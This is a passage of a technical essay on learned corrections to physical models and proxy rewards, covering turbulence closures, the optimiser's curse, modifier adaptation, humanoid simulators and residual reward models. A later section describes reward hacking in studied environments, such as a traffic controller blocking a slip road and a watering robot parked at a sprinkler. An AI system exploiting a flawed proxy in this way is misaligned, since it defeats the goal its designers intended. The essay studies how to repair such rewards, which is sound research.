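Turbulence models pose the same problem on the scale of an aircraft wing. Engineers usually calculate only the time-averaged flow, because following every eddy takes too much computation. Averaging leaves an unknown term, the stress that the eddies exert on the mean flow. A turbulence closure estimates it, commonly as

stress = ρ·ν_t·dU/dy

where ρ is the density of the air, U the mean speed, y the distance from the wall and ν_t the eddy viscosity, which measures how strongly the eddies mix the flow. Standard closures work well where air follows a smooth surface. They are much less reliable where the flow separates, meaning that it detaches from the surface, as it can behind a hump.

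One common correction multiplies the term that generates eddy viscosity by a factor β, so β = 1 leaves the closure unchanged. Engineers start with a measured flow and search for the value of β at each point that makes the simulation match the measurements. They then train a network to predict β from local properties of the flow, so they can apply the correction to other shapes. When the simulation runs with the network, β changes the flow, which changes the network's inputs, so this too is a coupled run.

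In 2022 NASA organised a symposium on machine learning in turbulence modelling and invited developers to run their corrected closures on a common set of flows, including a flat plate, a jet, an aerofoil and the separated flow behind a hump. No correction worked on all of them. Corrections that improved predictions of separated flows often failed to improve predictions of other flows, and a correction could worsen predictions of simple flows that the original closure already predicted well.

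The flat plate, a case engineers calibrated the original closure to get right, shows how easily this happens. Close to the wall, the eddy viscosity is roughly κ·u·y, where y is the distance from the wall, u is a speed set by the friction, and κ is about 0.41. The mean speed then rises with y at the rate u/(κ·y). If a network trained on the hump wrongly raised the eddy viscosity here by 20 per cent, this rate would fall by a sixth, and the predicted friction for a given air speed would be too high.

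Using only local inputs also limits the correction. Two flows can have the same local properties at one point but different upstream histories, and so may need different values of β there. No function of the local properties can then be right for both, however much data it is trained on. The climate networks have the same limit, since each takes inputs only from its own column.

Later work has added a shielding function that forces β back to 1 in flow that follows the wall. Corrections trained with this function have improved predictions of some separated flows outside their training data while preserving the flat-plate result. The shielding function turns the correction off where engineers have evidence that the closure is accurate, whereas Sanford and colleagues' novelty detector turns it off wherever inputs fall outside the training data, even if the prior model is poor there.

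## Optimising a design or a controller against a corrected model

Engineers correct their models of wings, reactors and robots largely to search for improvements, such as a shape with less drag or a more profitable way to run a plant. Model errors cause more trouble in search than in prediction because search favours candidates that the model overrates, as with the bioreactor's feeding schedules.

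### How large the favourable error is

Suppose a model scores several equally good designs, and each score has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. A test on randomly picked designs would show no bias, because the errors average zero. But the design with the highest score has the largest error, and the expected size of that error grows with the number of designs.

| Designs compared | Expected overestimate of the winner (standard deviations) |
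|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name, and the row for three designs is their illustration.

The overestimate is smaller when some designs really are better than others. If the true values also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation s_v, and the errors have standard deviation s_e, the winner's expected overestimate is

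m·s_e² / √(s_v² + s_e²)

where m is the number from the table. With 100 designs and both standard deviations equal to 1, the winner scores 3.55 above the average design on expectation, and half of that is real. The search is still worthwhile, though it delivers half of what it promised. With s_v = 3, the overestimate falls to 0.79. Smith and Winkler found the same tendency by simulation. Some of their original figures were wrong, but their correction of 2007 confirms that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart.

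As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the scores with Bayesian methods. In this example, the analyst would multiply each score's distance from the average by s_v²/(s_v² + s_e²), which removes the expected disappointment. This doesn't change the ranking, so the engineer builds the same design with a less optimistic forecast. The adjustment changes the choice only if the engineer knows which scores are less reliable. That is hard to know outside the training range, as the simple machine showed.

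Similar designs have similar errors, which the independence assumption leaves out. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, the expected overestimate among 100 equal designs falls from 2.51 to 0.79. A thousand nearly identical feeding schedules therefore produce a much smaller expected overestimate than a thousand schedules with independent errors. But correlation also makes the error vary smoothly between designs, so an optimiser that climbs the slope of the predicted value can follow the error, possibly out of the training range.

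The table also assumes that all errors have the same typical size. Suppose ten of the 100 designs lie outside the training range and their errors are five times as large. The winner will almost always be one of those ten, and its expected overestimate is at least 7.7.

### Optimising the simple machine

A search can run into systematic errors as well as random ones. Suppose running the simple machine at effort x costs 0.03x², and the engineer wants to maximise work minus this cost. The prior model is 0.65x, with the correct β, and a learned correction fits the data up to an effort of 4 and then fades to zero.

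The hybrid model puts the best effort at 10.8 and promises 3.52 units of net work. The machine would deliver 1.05 there, because the fallback leaves out friction. The true optimum is 1.92 units at an effort of about 6.3. Even an engineer who stopped at 4, the edge of the data, would get 1.69. (These figures and the later ones for this machine follow from the formulas.)

### Keeping the search inside the validity domain

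Process engineers have long restricted the optimiser to inputs for which they trust the model. In 2007, Kahrs and Marquardt proposed two criteria for the validity domain of a hybrid model and showed how to add them to an optimisation problem as constraints:

- The convex hull criterion checks that each learned part of the model only interpolates, meaning that its inputs stay inside the convex hull of its own training data.
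- The confidence interval criterion calculates an interval for the prediction of the whole hybrid model, so that the engineer can exclude inputs for which the prediction is too uncertain.

Their example was the steady-state optimisation of a process that makes ethylene glycol.

Applying the hull to each learned part separately allows a wider search over designs with a hybrid model than with a black box. In the bioreactor, an engineer can try a new feeding schedule or a larger tank as long as the network's own inputs, such as nutrient concentration, stay within the range of its training data. The mass balances account for the rest of the change, provided they still hold.

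A hull is also stricter than separate upper and lower limits on each input, which admit combinations that nobody has measured, as the limits detector in the climate model does. But the hull includes any gap in the middle of the data. A confidence interval usually widens in such a gap, which is one reason to use both criteria. The interval can still be narrow around a wrong answer if its formula ignores the discrepancy.

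*Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (2020) describes how to learn the boundary from the data. The method first looks for separate clusters and holes using topological data analysis, a set of techniques for detecting the shape of a cloud of points. If it finds any, it trains a one-class support vector machine, the kind of similarity test that Sanford and colleagues used as a novelty detector in their climate model. The fitted boundary then becomes a constraint in a global optimisation, which searches for the best permitted point overall instead of stopping at a local optimum. The method needs only examples of valid conditions, which suits engineering data because plants seldom record labelled examples of invalid ones.

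The climate group used its detector to switch the correction off. An optimiser needs a constraint that forbids the inputs the detector flags, because even with the correction off, the simple machine's model would still recommend an effort of 10.8.

A validity constraint requires no new measurements, but it rules out any improvement that lies beyond the data. For the simple machine, it loses 0.24 of the 1.92 available units. Inside the domain, the optimiser still selects solutions where the model's errors are favourable, though those errors should be smaller.

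### Modifier adaptation

Operators of a running plant can measure what happens at the operating point found by optimising the model. They can then refit the model's parameters to the measurements and optimise again. *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization* (2016), a review by Marchetti, François and colleagues, calls this the two-step approach. This approach reaches the plant's optimum only if the model meets certain adequacy conditions, which the review describes as difficult to achieve and to verify.

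For the simple machine, an engineer who refits β to the latest measurement after each run ends up at an effort of 7.8. The model then predicts the output there exactly, but its slope is wrong. It predicts that one more unit of effort would add 0.47 units of work, while the machine would add only 0.34. The net work is 1.82 units, which is below the optimum.

Modifier adaptation leaves the parameters alone and corrects the model's values and slopes at the current operating point. Suppose the operator wants to minimise a cost G₀(u) by choosing the inputs u, while a constraint such as a safety limit requires G₁(u) ≤ 0. With u_k as the current point, the procedure is:

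1. Minimise the corrected cost G₀(u) + λ₀·u, subject to the corrected constraint G₁(u) + ε + λ₁·(u − u_k) ≤ 0.
2. Run the plant at the proposed point and measure its cost and constraint.
3. Estimate how both would respond to a small change in each input.
4. Update ε to the gap between the measured and modelled constraint, and the λs to the gaps between the measured and modelled slopes. To keep the iterations stable, move each only a fraction η of the way from its old value to its new one.
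5. Repeat from step 1, if necessary with a limit on how far the next step may go.

The cost needs no correction to its value, because adding a constant would not move its minimum.

Starting from an effort of 4 with η = 1, the simple machine would run at 7.5, 5.7, 6.6, 6.1 and 6.3, and then settle at 6.28, the true optimum. The corrected model has the right slope there, though it is still wrong almost everywhere else. New data come from the points the optimiser selects, much as reward designers can ask people to judge the behaviour that an optimiser has just found.

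### What convergence guarantees

Suppose the procedure settles at a point where the modifiers equal the true gaps in value and slope. If that point meets the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the corrected model, it also meets them for the plant. These first-order conditions for an optimum mean roughly that no small permitted change would improve the cost. Marchetti and colleagues emphasise that this guarantee holds even if the model's equations have the wrong structure.

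The guarantee has several limits:

- The procedure has to settle. If effort were so cheap that the simple machine's best effort exceeded 20, each undamped step near the optimum would overshoot by more than the last. A smaller η would cure this.
- The model needs suitable curvature. If effort cost a fixed 0.3 units of work per unit, the model of net work would be a straight line whatever its slope. The optimiser would jump back and forth between the lowest and highest permitted efforts.
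- The first-order conditions can hold at a merely local optimum, or at a point that is no optimum at all. Faulwasser and Bonvin, in *On the Use of Second-Order Modifiers for Real-Time Optimization*, also correct the curvature, which lets the operator check whether the plant has reached a local optimum.
- Matching at the final point says nothing about the points tried on the way, and some of them may break a safety limit.

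Measuring slopes is the main practical difficulty. In *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization*, del Rio Chanona, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020) work through a small problem with two inputs. The plant's cost is 1.0 at the model's optimum and 0.145 at the plant's true optimum. Their measurements have a noise variance of 0.001, and they estimate slopes by moving each input by 0.1, which gives each slope an error with a standard deviation of about 0.45. The true slopes of the cost at the optimum are only 0.34 and −0.42, so an estimate could easily have the wrong sign.

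A larger test movement would reduce the effect of noise on the estimated slope, but would add error if the plant's response is curved. The operator can also estimate the slopes from earlier operating points. In a doctoral thesis, Marchetti (2009) derived an upper bound on the error in these estimates and used it as a constraint when choosing the next point. The operator may then have to choose a less profitable point to get a better estimate.

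### Gaussian-process corrections and trust regions

In 2018, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the separate modifiers with Gaussian processes trained on the measured gaps between plant and model. This also takes the additive form, with one Gaussian process correcting the cost function and one correcting each constraint. A Gaussian process uses all the measurements it is given, estimates slopes without separate test movements, and can also correct the model's curvature.

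del Rio Chanona and colleagues combine these corrections with a trust region, a zone around the current operating point that the next step may not leave. After each run, they compare the improvement with the prediction:

ρ = actual reduction in cost / predicted reduction in cost

In their case studies, the rules are:

- If ρ is below 0.2, return to the old operating point and multiply the radius of the trust region by 0.8.
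- If ρ is above 0.8 and the step went right to the edge, accept it and multiply the radius by 1.2.
- Otherwise, accept the step and keep the radius.

The plant also returns to its old point if the new one violates a hard constraint. The new measurement always goes into the training data, so even a failed step improves the correction. Three failures in a row roughly halve the radius.

For the simple machine, the first step of modifier adaptation, from 4 to 7.5, had a predicted gain of 0.37 units, but the actual gain would be 0.17. The ratio of actual to predicted gain is 0.45, so if the radius allowed a step that long, these rules would accept the step and leave the radius unchanged. They reject a step only when the actual gain is less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The search can therefore use a model that overestimates gains, provided the model correctly predicts which direction is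 an improvement.

Del Rio Chanona and colleagues let the Gaussian processes return to a constant far from the data, and call this safe. But a constant correction to the cost function leaves the optimum where the uncorrected model puts it, which is 10.8 for the simple machine. The trust region is important because it limits the step, which prevents the search from jumping there in one move.

Always taking the best predicted point can also stop the search too early, because the search may never collect the data that would show another direction was better. The remedy is to minimise μ(u) − βσ(u) instead, where μ is the predicted cost, σ is its standard deviation and β is a positive weight. This favours points where the prediction is uncertain. del Rio Chanona and colleagues report that their algorithm could miss the optimum without the βσ(u) term, and found it efficiently and reliably with it.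 Their tests were simulations, including a bioreactor with a dozen decision variables. They don't claim that the algorithm always converges, because they left out conditions that would have slowed it down in practice.

### A humanoid robot trained in a corrected simulator

A robot's controller is harder to optimise than a plant's operating point. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, a network that turns sensor readings into commands, by trial and error. This takes far more attempts than a real robot could withstand, so engineers train the policy in a simulator, where it can learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

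*World Translation* (2026) distinguishes corrections to a simulator's output from corrections to its input. Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-UAN*, chose the input for their Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. Their network adjusts the target position sent to each simulated motor:

target for the simulator = target from the policy + learned correction

The network's only input is the last 60 milliseconds of each joint's position error and speed. The simulator's equations still account for gravity, the robot's mass and its contact with the ground, whatever the network returns.

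Fey and colleagues recorded 6.5 minutes of walking as training data. They replayed the recorded commands in the simulator for 0.48 seconds at a time and trained the network to make the simulated joints move like the real ones. Each replay has to begin with the right force between foot and floor, and raising the simulated robot by 2 millimetres roughly halves that force. If the starting position were wrong, the network would learn to compensate for the error, much as a hybrid model's parameter can absorb missing physics. Fey and colleagues therefore estimated the starting position from the robot's own sensors. In a simulated test, using this estimate raised the share of runs in which the robot stayed up for 20 seconds from 49.8 to 96.7 per cent.

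They then froze the correction, trained new policies in the corrected simulator, and ran only the policies on the robot. The tests went well beyond the recorded walking:

- Running took 20 per cent less motor torque than with a policy from the uncorrected simulator, at similar speeds. Told to run at 3 metres a second, three times the highest speed commanded in the recordings, the robot reached 3.13. The baseline policy triggered the motors' overheating protection within seconds.
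- The error in the force that the robot applied with its hand fell by about 43 per cent.
- Policies from both simulators could copy a recorded human jump. Fey and colleagues then added a reward for height. The policy from the uncorrected simulator failed on landing, while the one from the corrected simulator jumped higher and landed stably, even when pushed.

The jumps show the effect of search most clearly. The uncorrected simulator was good enough for imitating a jump but failed when an optimiser searched for the highest one. Fey and colleagues consider this consistent with a policy that exploited errors in the motor model.

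The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the correction, because the baseline policies also trained with random variations in some of the robot's properties, which can make a policy more cautious. The running results come from five trials per speed, and the force results from four trials per force. Running may also be less of an extrapolation for the correction than for the robot, since the network takes input from one joint at a time rather than the whole gait. The network cannot represent joints that affect one another or motors that weaken as they heat up.

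*ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment with the same type of robot, also corrected the commands sent to the simulator and had similar but smaller results outside its data. Retraining in the corrected simulator reduced the average error in body position from 159 to 112 millimetres on a motion missing from the recordings, and from 61 to 50 millimetres on a kick that was in them. Two motions are a small sample, but retraining still helped on the new one.

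Gao and colleagues also compared correcting a simulator's input with correcting its output, using a second simulator in place of the real robot. On the hardest motions, policies succeeded every time whether they were trained in the uncorrected simulator or with the input correction. Training with the output correction lowered the success rate to 67 per cent. That correction overfitted, and its errors grew from step to step.

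### What the remedies cost

Modifier adaptation can find improvements that a validity constraint forbids, but the plant has to run at every trial point. With a dozen inputs, moving each one separately to estimate the slopes takes 13 runs per iteration. At one run a day, five iterations would take 65 days, and the plant's optimum could move in the meantime. A Gaussian process needs one run per iteration after its initial data, though it may need more iterations. Neither approach helps with a design that engineers build only once, so a validity constraint or a prototype is the realistic choice there.

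Robot data can also be hard to collect. Gao and colleagues broke two robots while collecting theirs. They estimated that correcting all 23 joints would take more than 400 recorded motions, so they corrected only the four ankle joints and used 100 motions. Correcting a physics simulator takes much less data than learning everything. In a simulated test by Fey and colleagues, five minutes of data were enough for the correction to match the time an expert policy stayed upright. A fully learned model with about 33 hours of data reached at most 38 per cent of that time. They describe the fully learned model as a best-effort adaptation of someone else's method, not a definitive benchmark.

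Fully learned models can work with less data if the data are varied. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) used about 30 minutes of recordings per condition to retrain a two-legged robot for a heavy load and for an oily floor. The retrained policies succeeded in four of five trials with the load and in all five on oil, whereas the original policy failed every time. They varied the data by recording 20 different policies. A model trained on data from a single policy predicted steady walking for a candidate policy that collapsed immediately in a detailed simulator.

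Dai and colleagues also penalised the policy during training for entering states where their model was uncertain, and varied the strength of the penalty. In simulated tests on the slippery floor, the policy succeeded 78 per cent of the time with no penalty, 94 per cent with a moderate penalty and 60 per cent with a penalty ten times as strong as the moderate one. Without the penalty, the policy exploited the model's errors. With the strongest penalty, it hardly improved on what it already did.

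The plant algorithm treats uncertainty in the opposite way, since its term −βσ makes uncertain points more attractive. Both choices make sense, because the two methods get measurements at different times. The operator measures the plant after every step, so an overly optimistic prediction leads to one poor run, and the result is then added to the training data. Dai and colleagues' policy trains entirely inside the model, so no measurement corrects an error until the policy runs on the robot, where the error can make the robot fall.

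## Residual reward models and their tests

Residual reward models add a correction learned from people's judgements to a proxy reward. They address cases where the designer is unsure of the reward itself, whereas the engineers in the robot experiments knew which reward they wanted to maximise but were unsure of the simulator.

### Fitting a correction to comparisons

In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao and colleagues write the reward for taking action a in state s as

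r̂(s, a) = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a, r⁰(s, a))

Here r⁰ is the frozen proxy reward, and r′ is the learned correction, a neural network that takes the proxy's value as an extra input.

An engineer can measure how much work a machine delivers at a given effort, but nobody can measure the true reward of a single movement. Instead, a person watches two short segments of behaviour, A and B, and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, turns rewards into the probability of each choice:

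P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A))

R_A and R_B are the sums of r̂ over the steps of segments A and B. If the sums are equal, the person is as likely to pick A as B. If R_A is 2 points higher than R_B, the person picks A 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The robot then learns from the corrected reward, people compare segments of its new behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

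The fit depends only on differences between summed rewards. If a useful step and a pointless one always occur together, no comparison can show which one led to the preference.

### What comparisons leave open

In Cao and colleagues' experiments, every segment lasts 50 steps, so adding a constant c to each step's reward adds 50c to the total for both segments being compared and leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The constant does no harm if all episodes have the same length, as they do in those experiments. If an episode can end early, a positive constant encourages the robot to prolong it, and a negative one encourages the robot to end it.

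Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what else remains open when the amount of data is unlimited:

- Suppose people compare whole trajectories from the start, with the random mistakes that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Anyone can then add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′ without changing the predicted choices. Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and Φ is any function with the same value at every starting state. Over a whole trajectory, these terms cancel except for −Φ(start). A constant Φ gives the constant shift described above.
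- If people also compare fragments of any length, including single steps, the data fix the reward for every transition that can occur.
- If people never make mistakes, the scale of the reward remains open too. A choice then shows only which option is better, whereas the frequency of mistakes shows how close the two options are.

Adding such a Φ term doesn't change which policies are optimal, so it matters little while the environment stays the same. The more serious gap is that comparisons provide no information about transitions that cannot occur in the training environment, and some of these may become possible elsewhere. Skalse and colleagues note that if the reachable states in the new environment differ greatly from those in training, the learned reward there depends mostly on the learning algorithm's tendencies.

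They prove a stronger result for rewards inferred from demonstrations. Wherever an action has different effects in the new environment, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can give that action any expected value. This assumes that the reward can depend on the state an action leads to. The result matters for residual reward models because some use a reward learned from demonstrations as the proxy.

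Real datasets leave much more of the reward undetermined, because people compare only a small fraction of possible behaviour. Suppose they compare different ways of pushing a cup, and different ways of lifting it, but never a push with a lift. Their choices don't determine whether pushing or lifting is better overall. In a residual reward model, the proxy provides a ranking of the two, but the network also adds a correction to each, and no label constrains the difference between those corrections.

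### Robots with imperfect proxies

Cao and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated tasks, with ten random seeds for each. In six tasks a robot arm pressed buttons, swept a puck into a hole or worked with doors, and two of these six used camera images. In the other two, legged robots learned to walk. A script stood in for the human judges and picked the segment with the higher true reward. The team tried three kinds of proxy:

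- a simple hand-written formula, such as minus the distance from the gripper to the object and from the object to its goal;
- a program that GPT-5 wrote after receiving the task's source code;
- a reward inferred from demonstrations.

All three versions of the residual method outperformed the main baseline, PEBBLE, a 2021 method that learns the whole reward from comparisons. On two of the arm tasks, policies trained on the proxy alone succeeded at most 60 per cent of the time, while those trained on the corrected reward always succeeded. When the team sharply cut the number of comparisons, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60 per cent, but the residual method stayed at 85 per cent or more with the hand-written and GPT-5 proxies.

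A plausible proxy reward can still favor the wrong behavior. For one walking robot, GPT-5's proxy correctly included speed, posture and height but added the three terms, whereas the true reward multiplies posture by speed. A robot that stands still at the right height therefore collects half of the maximum proxy reward. The correction has to cancel this before it can encourage walking, and the robots learned more slowly than with a proxy that only rewarded staying upright.

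*CoRe* (2026) also adds a learned correction, computed from images, to a reward written by a language model. It generates four candidates for the written reward in each of five rounds and selects among them by their agreement with preference labels. An earlier method, Eureka, selected candidates by task completion. Selecting by preferences removes the need for a measure of task success, but the written reward is then no longer independent of the labels, so its agreement with them is weaker evidence that it will be right elsewhere.

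Cao and colleagues also ran the button-pressing task with incorrect labels. The table gives the final success rates in per cent. In the first column, the simulated judge makes mistakes mostly on close calls, as in the Bradley–Terry model. In the other two columns, it reverses a fixed share of its choices, however obvious the right answer is.

| Proxy | Mistakes on close calls | 10% reversed | 15% reversed |
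|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 71.8 | 16.0 | 2.3 |
| Hand-written | 98.5 | 98.8 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5 | 94.9 | 91.3 | 48.7 |
| From demonstrations | 86.6 | 46.5 | 28.8 |

The first column uses PEBBLE as the baseline, while the other two use MRN with longer training, so the columns are not directly comparable. Within each column the proxy helps a great deal, probably because bad labels corrupt only the correction. But with the hand-written proxy, success still fell by more than half when the share of reversed labels rose from 10 to 15 per cent.

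For one further task, opening a window, five volunteers supplied real judgements. With 400 comparisons, the residual method learned faster than PEBBLE and succeeded more often. The volunteers saw each segment's total reward on screen as a guide for ambiguous pairs, so their labels may have been less noisy than unaided human judgements.

These experiments provide little evidence about extrapolation. In the arm tasks, new comparisons arrived every 5,000 steps, so labels were collected in each region the optimiser reached, much as plant measurements are in modifier adaptation. The team also ran finished policies on a physical robot arm, where they worked well, but the reward model was no longer in use by then.

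### A proxy with the wrong sign

In another test, Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the hand-written proxy, so that it rewarded the arm for staying away from the button. A policy trained on this proxy alone learned nothing useful. With the learned correction, the arm still reached a 100 per cent success rate.

If the correction is r′ = −2r⁰, the sum is −r⁰, which is the original proxy with the right sign. The network receives r⁰ as an input, so it only has to learn that lower proxy values go with preferred behaviour. A tanh function limits the correction to between −1 and 1, but this range is wide enough because the hand-written proxies vary by about 1 at most. For r⁰ between 0 and 1, the network can return 1 − 2r⁰, which stays within the limits, and the added constant doesn't affect the comparisons.

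The reversed proxy dominated the corrected reward for roughly the first 30,000 training steps. By about 50,000 steps, the corrected reward agreed with nearly all the true preferences, and the correction soon outweighed the proxy. On a second task, unlocking a door, the correction again extracted useful information from the reversed proxy, but learning was slower than with PEBBLE, which used no proxy.

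The result means that the proxy constrains the sum only weakly where there are labels. The network can use the proxy as an informative input and still override it completely. Good results with a sensible proxy therefore don't show that the proxy restrained the correction. Cao and colleagues derived their method from a prior distribution centred on the proxy, which leads to a penalty on the squared correction, but in practice they replaced the penalty with the cap. Unlike the penalty, the cap adds nothing to the loss when a correction reverses the proxy, as long as the correction stays within the limit.

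Outside the range covered by the labels, the proxy can again dominate the corrected reward. As an invented example, suppose the reversed proxy is d, the distance from the button, and the network has learned the correction −tanh(2d). Close to the button, the corrected reward falls as the arm moves away, as it should. Past a distance of about 0.44, the reward starts to rise, because the correction is approaching its limit of −1 while the proxy keeps growing. At a distance of 2, the arm earns 1.0, compared with 0 for touching the button.

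A proxy with the right sign, −d, gives the opposite result. The corrected reward is at least −1 at the button and less than −1 at any distance above 2, so no capped correction, however badly it extrapolates, can rank those distances above the button. This guarantee depends entirely on the proxy being right far from the labels.

### Repairing rewards that invite hacking

Most of Cao and colleagues' proxies led the robot roughly towards its goal. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, studied proxies that lead a capable optimiser badly astray. They used four simulated environments from earlier work on reward hacking:

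- A traffic controller steers autonomous cars near a motorway slip road. The proxy is the average speed of all vehicles, and the optimiser raises it by blocking the slip road so that nobody can merge.
- A government sets lockdown rules during a pandemic. The proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, so strict rules stay in place even when few people are infected.
- A controller gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. The proxy emphasises the cost of treatment, and the optimiser saves money at the expense of the patient's health.
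- A robot waters tomatoes on a small grid. Visiting a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered, so the robot goes there and stays.

Their method also adds a learned correction, g, to the frozen proxy, but it changes the choice of comparisons and the loss. In each round, it pairs behaviour from a policy trained on the current reward with behaviour from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. The reference policy doesn't have to be good, as long as it provides a contrast with whatever the optimiser has found.

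The loss adds two penalties to the usual Bradley–Terry term. If the original proxy ranks a pair correctly, the first penalty pulls the correction towards zero on both trajectories. If the proxy ranks the pair wrongly, the second penalty pulls the correction towards zero on the preferred trajectory only.

Suppose the proxy gives 10 points to blocking the slip road and 6 to ordinary driving, and the judge prefers ordinary driving. A correction could match this preference by raising the score for ordinary driving by more than 4 points or by lowering the score for blocking by more than 4, and the comparison doesn't determine which. The second penalty favours lowering the score for blocking. This suits proxies whose main fault is that they reward some behaviour too much, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the most common cause of reward hacking. Both penalties weaken as comparisons accumulate,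 so the correction can eventually raise a score if that is needed to fit them.

The main comparison used three random seeds, and the team later added six more. In every environment except traffic, reward repair did significantly better than every other method in at least one round. After the first round, no other method did significantly better than reward repair in any environment. Reward repair beat the reference policy in every environment, and it worked about as well when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network.

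The method needs many labels. Each round took 361 comparisons for traffic and the tomato grid, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. A simulated judge that knew the true reward supplied every label. The team also tuned the networks on comparisons that included behaviour from a policy trained on the true reward, which a real designer would not have. They did the same for the rival methods, so this probably affects the absolute results more than the ranking.

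### Why the plain correction did badly

One of the rivals was Cao and colleagues' method, which did poorly on these benchmarks. On the tomato grid, the reason is easy to follow:

1. The first policy maximises the proxy, so it walks to the sprinkler.
2. The comparisons pair trajectories from this policy with one another. All of them head for the sprinkler, but some pass more tomatoes on the way, and the judge prefers those.
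3. The correction therefore raises the reward for the squares on that route.
4. The next policy takes the same route again and never visits the tomatoes in the other half of the grid.

Every label is accurate, and the fitted reward fits them well. But the labels cover only one part of the grid, and the raised rewards keep the policy there. The cap on the correction may have made this problem worse, because a correction of at most 1 can't cancel a larger bonus, though nobody tested the cap's effect separately.

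In most cases, reward repair needed both the comparison with a reference policy and the new loss. With the standard loss, the correction raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, and the new policy copied it without trying to water the remaining tomatoes. When the new loss was added to Cao and colleagues' method, that method still did worse than reward repair in every environment except traffic.

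A reward learned from scratch failed on the same grid in another way. After 1,800 comparisons, it gave the robot credit for entering any square with a tomato, because trajectories with more such visits had been preferred. This fit the comparisons, but the true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. Optimising the learned reward therefore kept the robot on a single tomato square.

Cao and colleagues' method tolerated random proxy values on the button task, but reward repair did not reach near-optimal performance on the tomato grid when the proxy was a randomly initialised network. This is possibly because Cao's correction receives the proxy value as an input and can learn to subtract it. The loss for reward repair also relies on the proxy wherever it ranks a pair correctly, which a random proxy does about half the time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that without an informative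 proxy, learning the reward from scratch is probably better.

They also prove that once the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it performs at least as well as the reference policy. The proof requires error-free labels and comparisons that cover all the behaviour the two policies can produce, and the experiments met neither condition in full. The guarantee is also weak if the reference policy is random, because a random policy is easy to beat.

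The policy can also settle too early. Suppose the repaired reward leads it to an option that is better than the reference but not the best available. The proxy now ranks that option and the reference correctly, so the loss discourages further correction, and nothing prompts the policy to try the best option.

### Optimising the repaired reward for longer

Reward repair normally collects new comparisons after each round of optimisation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested the repaired reward without new comparisons. They kept it fixed and trained new policies on it from different starting weights, for more steps than the repair had used.

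Performance held up in the traffic environment and improved in the pandemic environment. In the insulin environment, the new policies were close to the best achievable at first, but got worse when trained for substantially longer. The team recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair, which in effect sets a validity limit on the amount of optimisation rather than on the inputs.

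They don't establish why insulin was different. One possible reason is that the simulated judge discounted later steps. It compared segments of up to 1,920 steps but gave each step 0.99 times the weight of the one before, so the first 460 steps carried about 99 per cent of the total weight. The labels therefore contained very little information about anything later. Trajectories in the other environments lasted only 100 to 300 steps, so a larger share of each one affected the labels.

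This is the most direct evidence on how a corrected proxy behaves after an optimiser has moved away from the labelled behaviour, but it covers only three simulated environments with three seeds each, and the reward failed in one environment. The published curves show true performance but not how far the policies had moved from the behaviour that the judge compared, so the traffic result could mean that the correction extrapolated well or that longer training barely changed the policy.

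### Language models

There is even less work on language models. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have added a learned correction to a proxy reward, trained a language model on the sum, and tested the result outside the labelled data. Such a study may exist under another name, since terminology varies as much in this field as it does in engineering.

The closest methods correct a language model's answers instead of a reward model's scores. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) trains a small module as a residual to a larger language model, so the prior model is a policy. The module adjusts the probabilities of the larger model's answers. An earlier method, the Aligner, learns the difference between preferred and rejected answers and applies it to another model's output. Neither method shows how a corrected reward model would score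 unfamiliar answers.

Standard training for language models also has an additive form. Developers usually maximise a learned reward r minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model π has moved from the base model π_base. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the known solution to this problem. Taking logarithms, it reads

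log π(y) = log π_base(y) + r(y)/λ − constant

for each answer y to a given question. The base model takes the place of the prior model, and the reward supplies the correction. If the reward gives every answer the same score, only the base model's own behaviour remains.

The larger the weight λ, the closer the trained model stays to the base model. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the base model and equally good, but the reward model overrates one of them by 1 point. The trained model gives the overrated answer about 2.7 times as often as the other when λ = 1, and about 22,000 times as often when λ = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that the gap between training on the ideal reward and training on an imperfect one grows as the error in the reward grows and as λ shrinks.

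They also prove that averaging the scores of n reward models brings the result closer to the ideal, with a remaining error proportional to 1/√n. This requires the models' errors to average out. Models trained on the same comparisons may all be wrong in the same direction about answers that nobody compared, and averaging would not remove that shared error.

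## Whether a proxy reward can serve as the fallback that physics provides

When the learned correction in a residual reward model fades, only the proxy reward remains. To be as useful as a sound physical model at that point, the proxy has to rank behaviour roughly correctly in situations that nobody has judged. Engineers have good reason to expect some physical equations to stay roughly correct in untested conditions, but designers choose many proxies for reasons other than their accuracy in new situations.

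### Mechanism and correlation

Water that boils off in the crystalliser leaves the tank, whatever the temperature and however the operator runs the batch. The mass balance will hold even in a batch unlike any on record, because mass is always conserved. We can trust it for that reason, more than for its fit to earlier batches.

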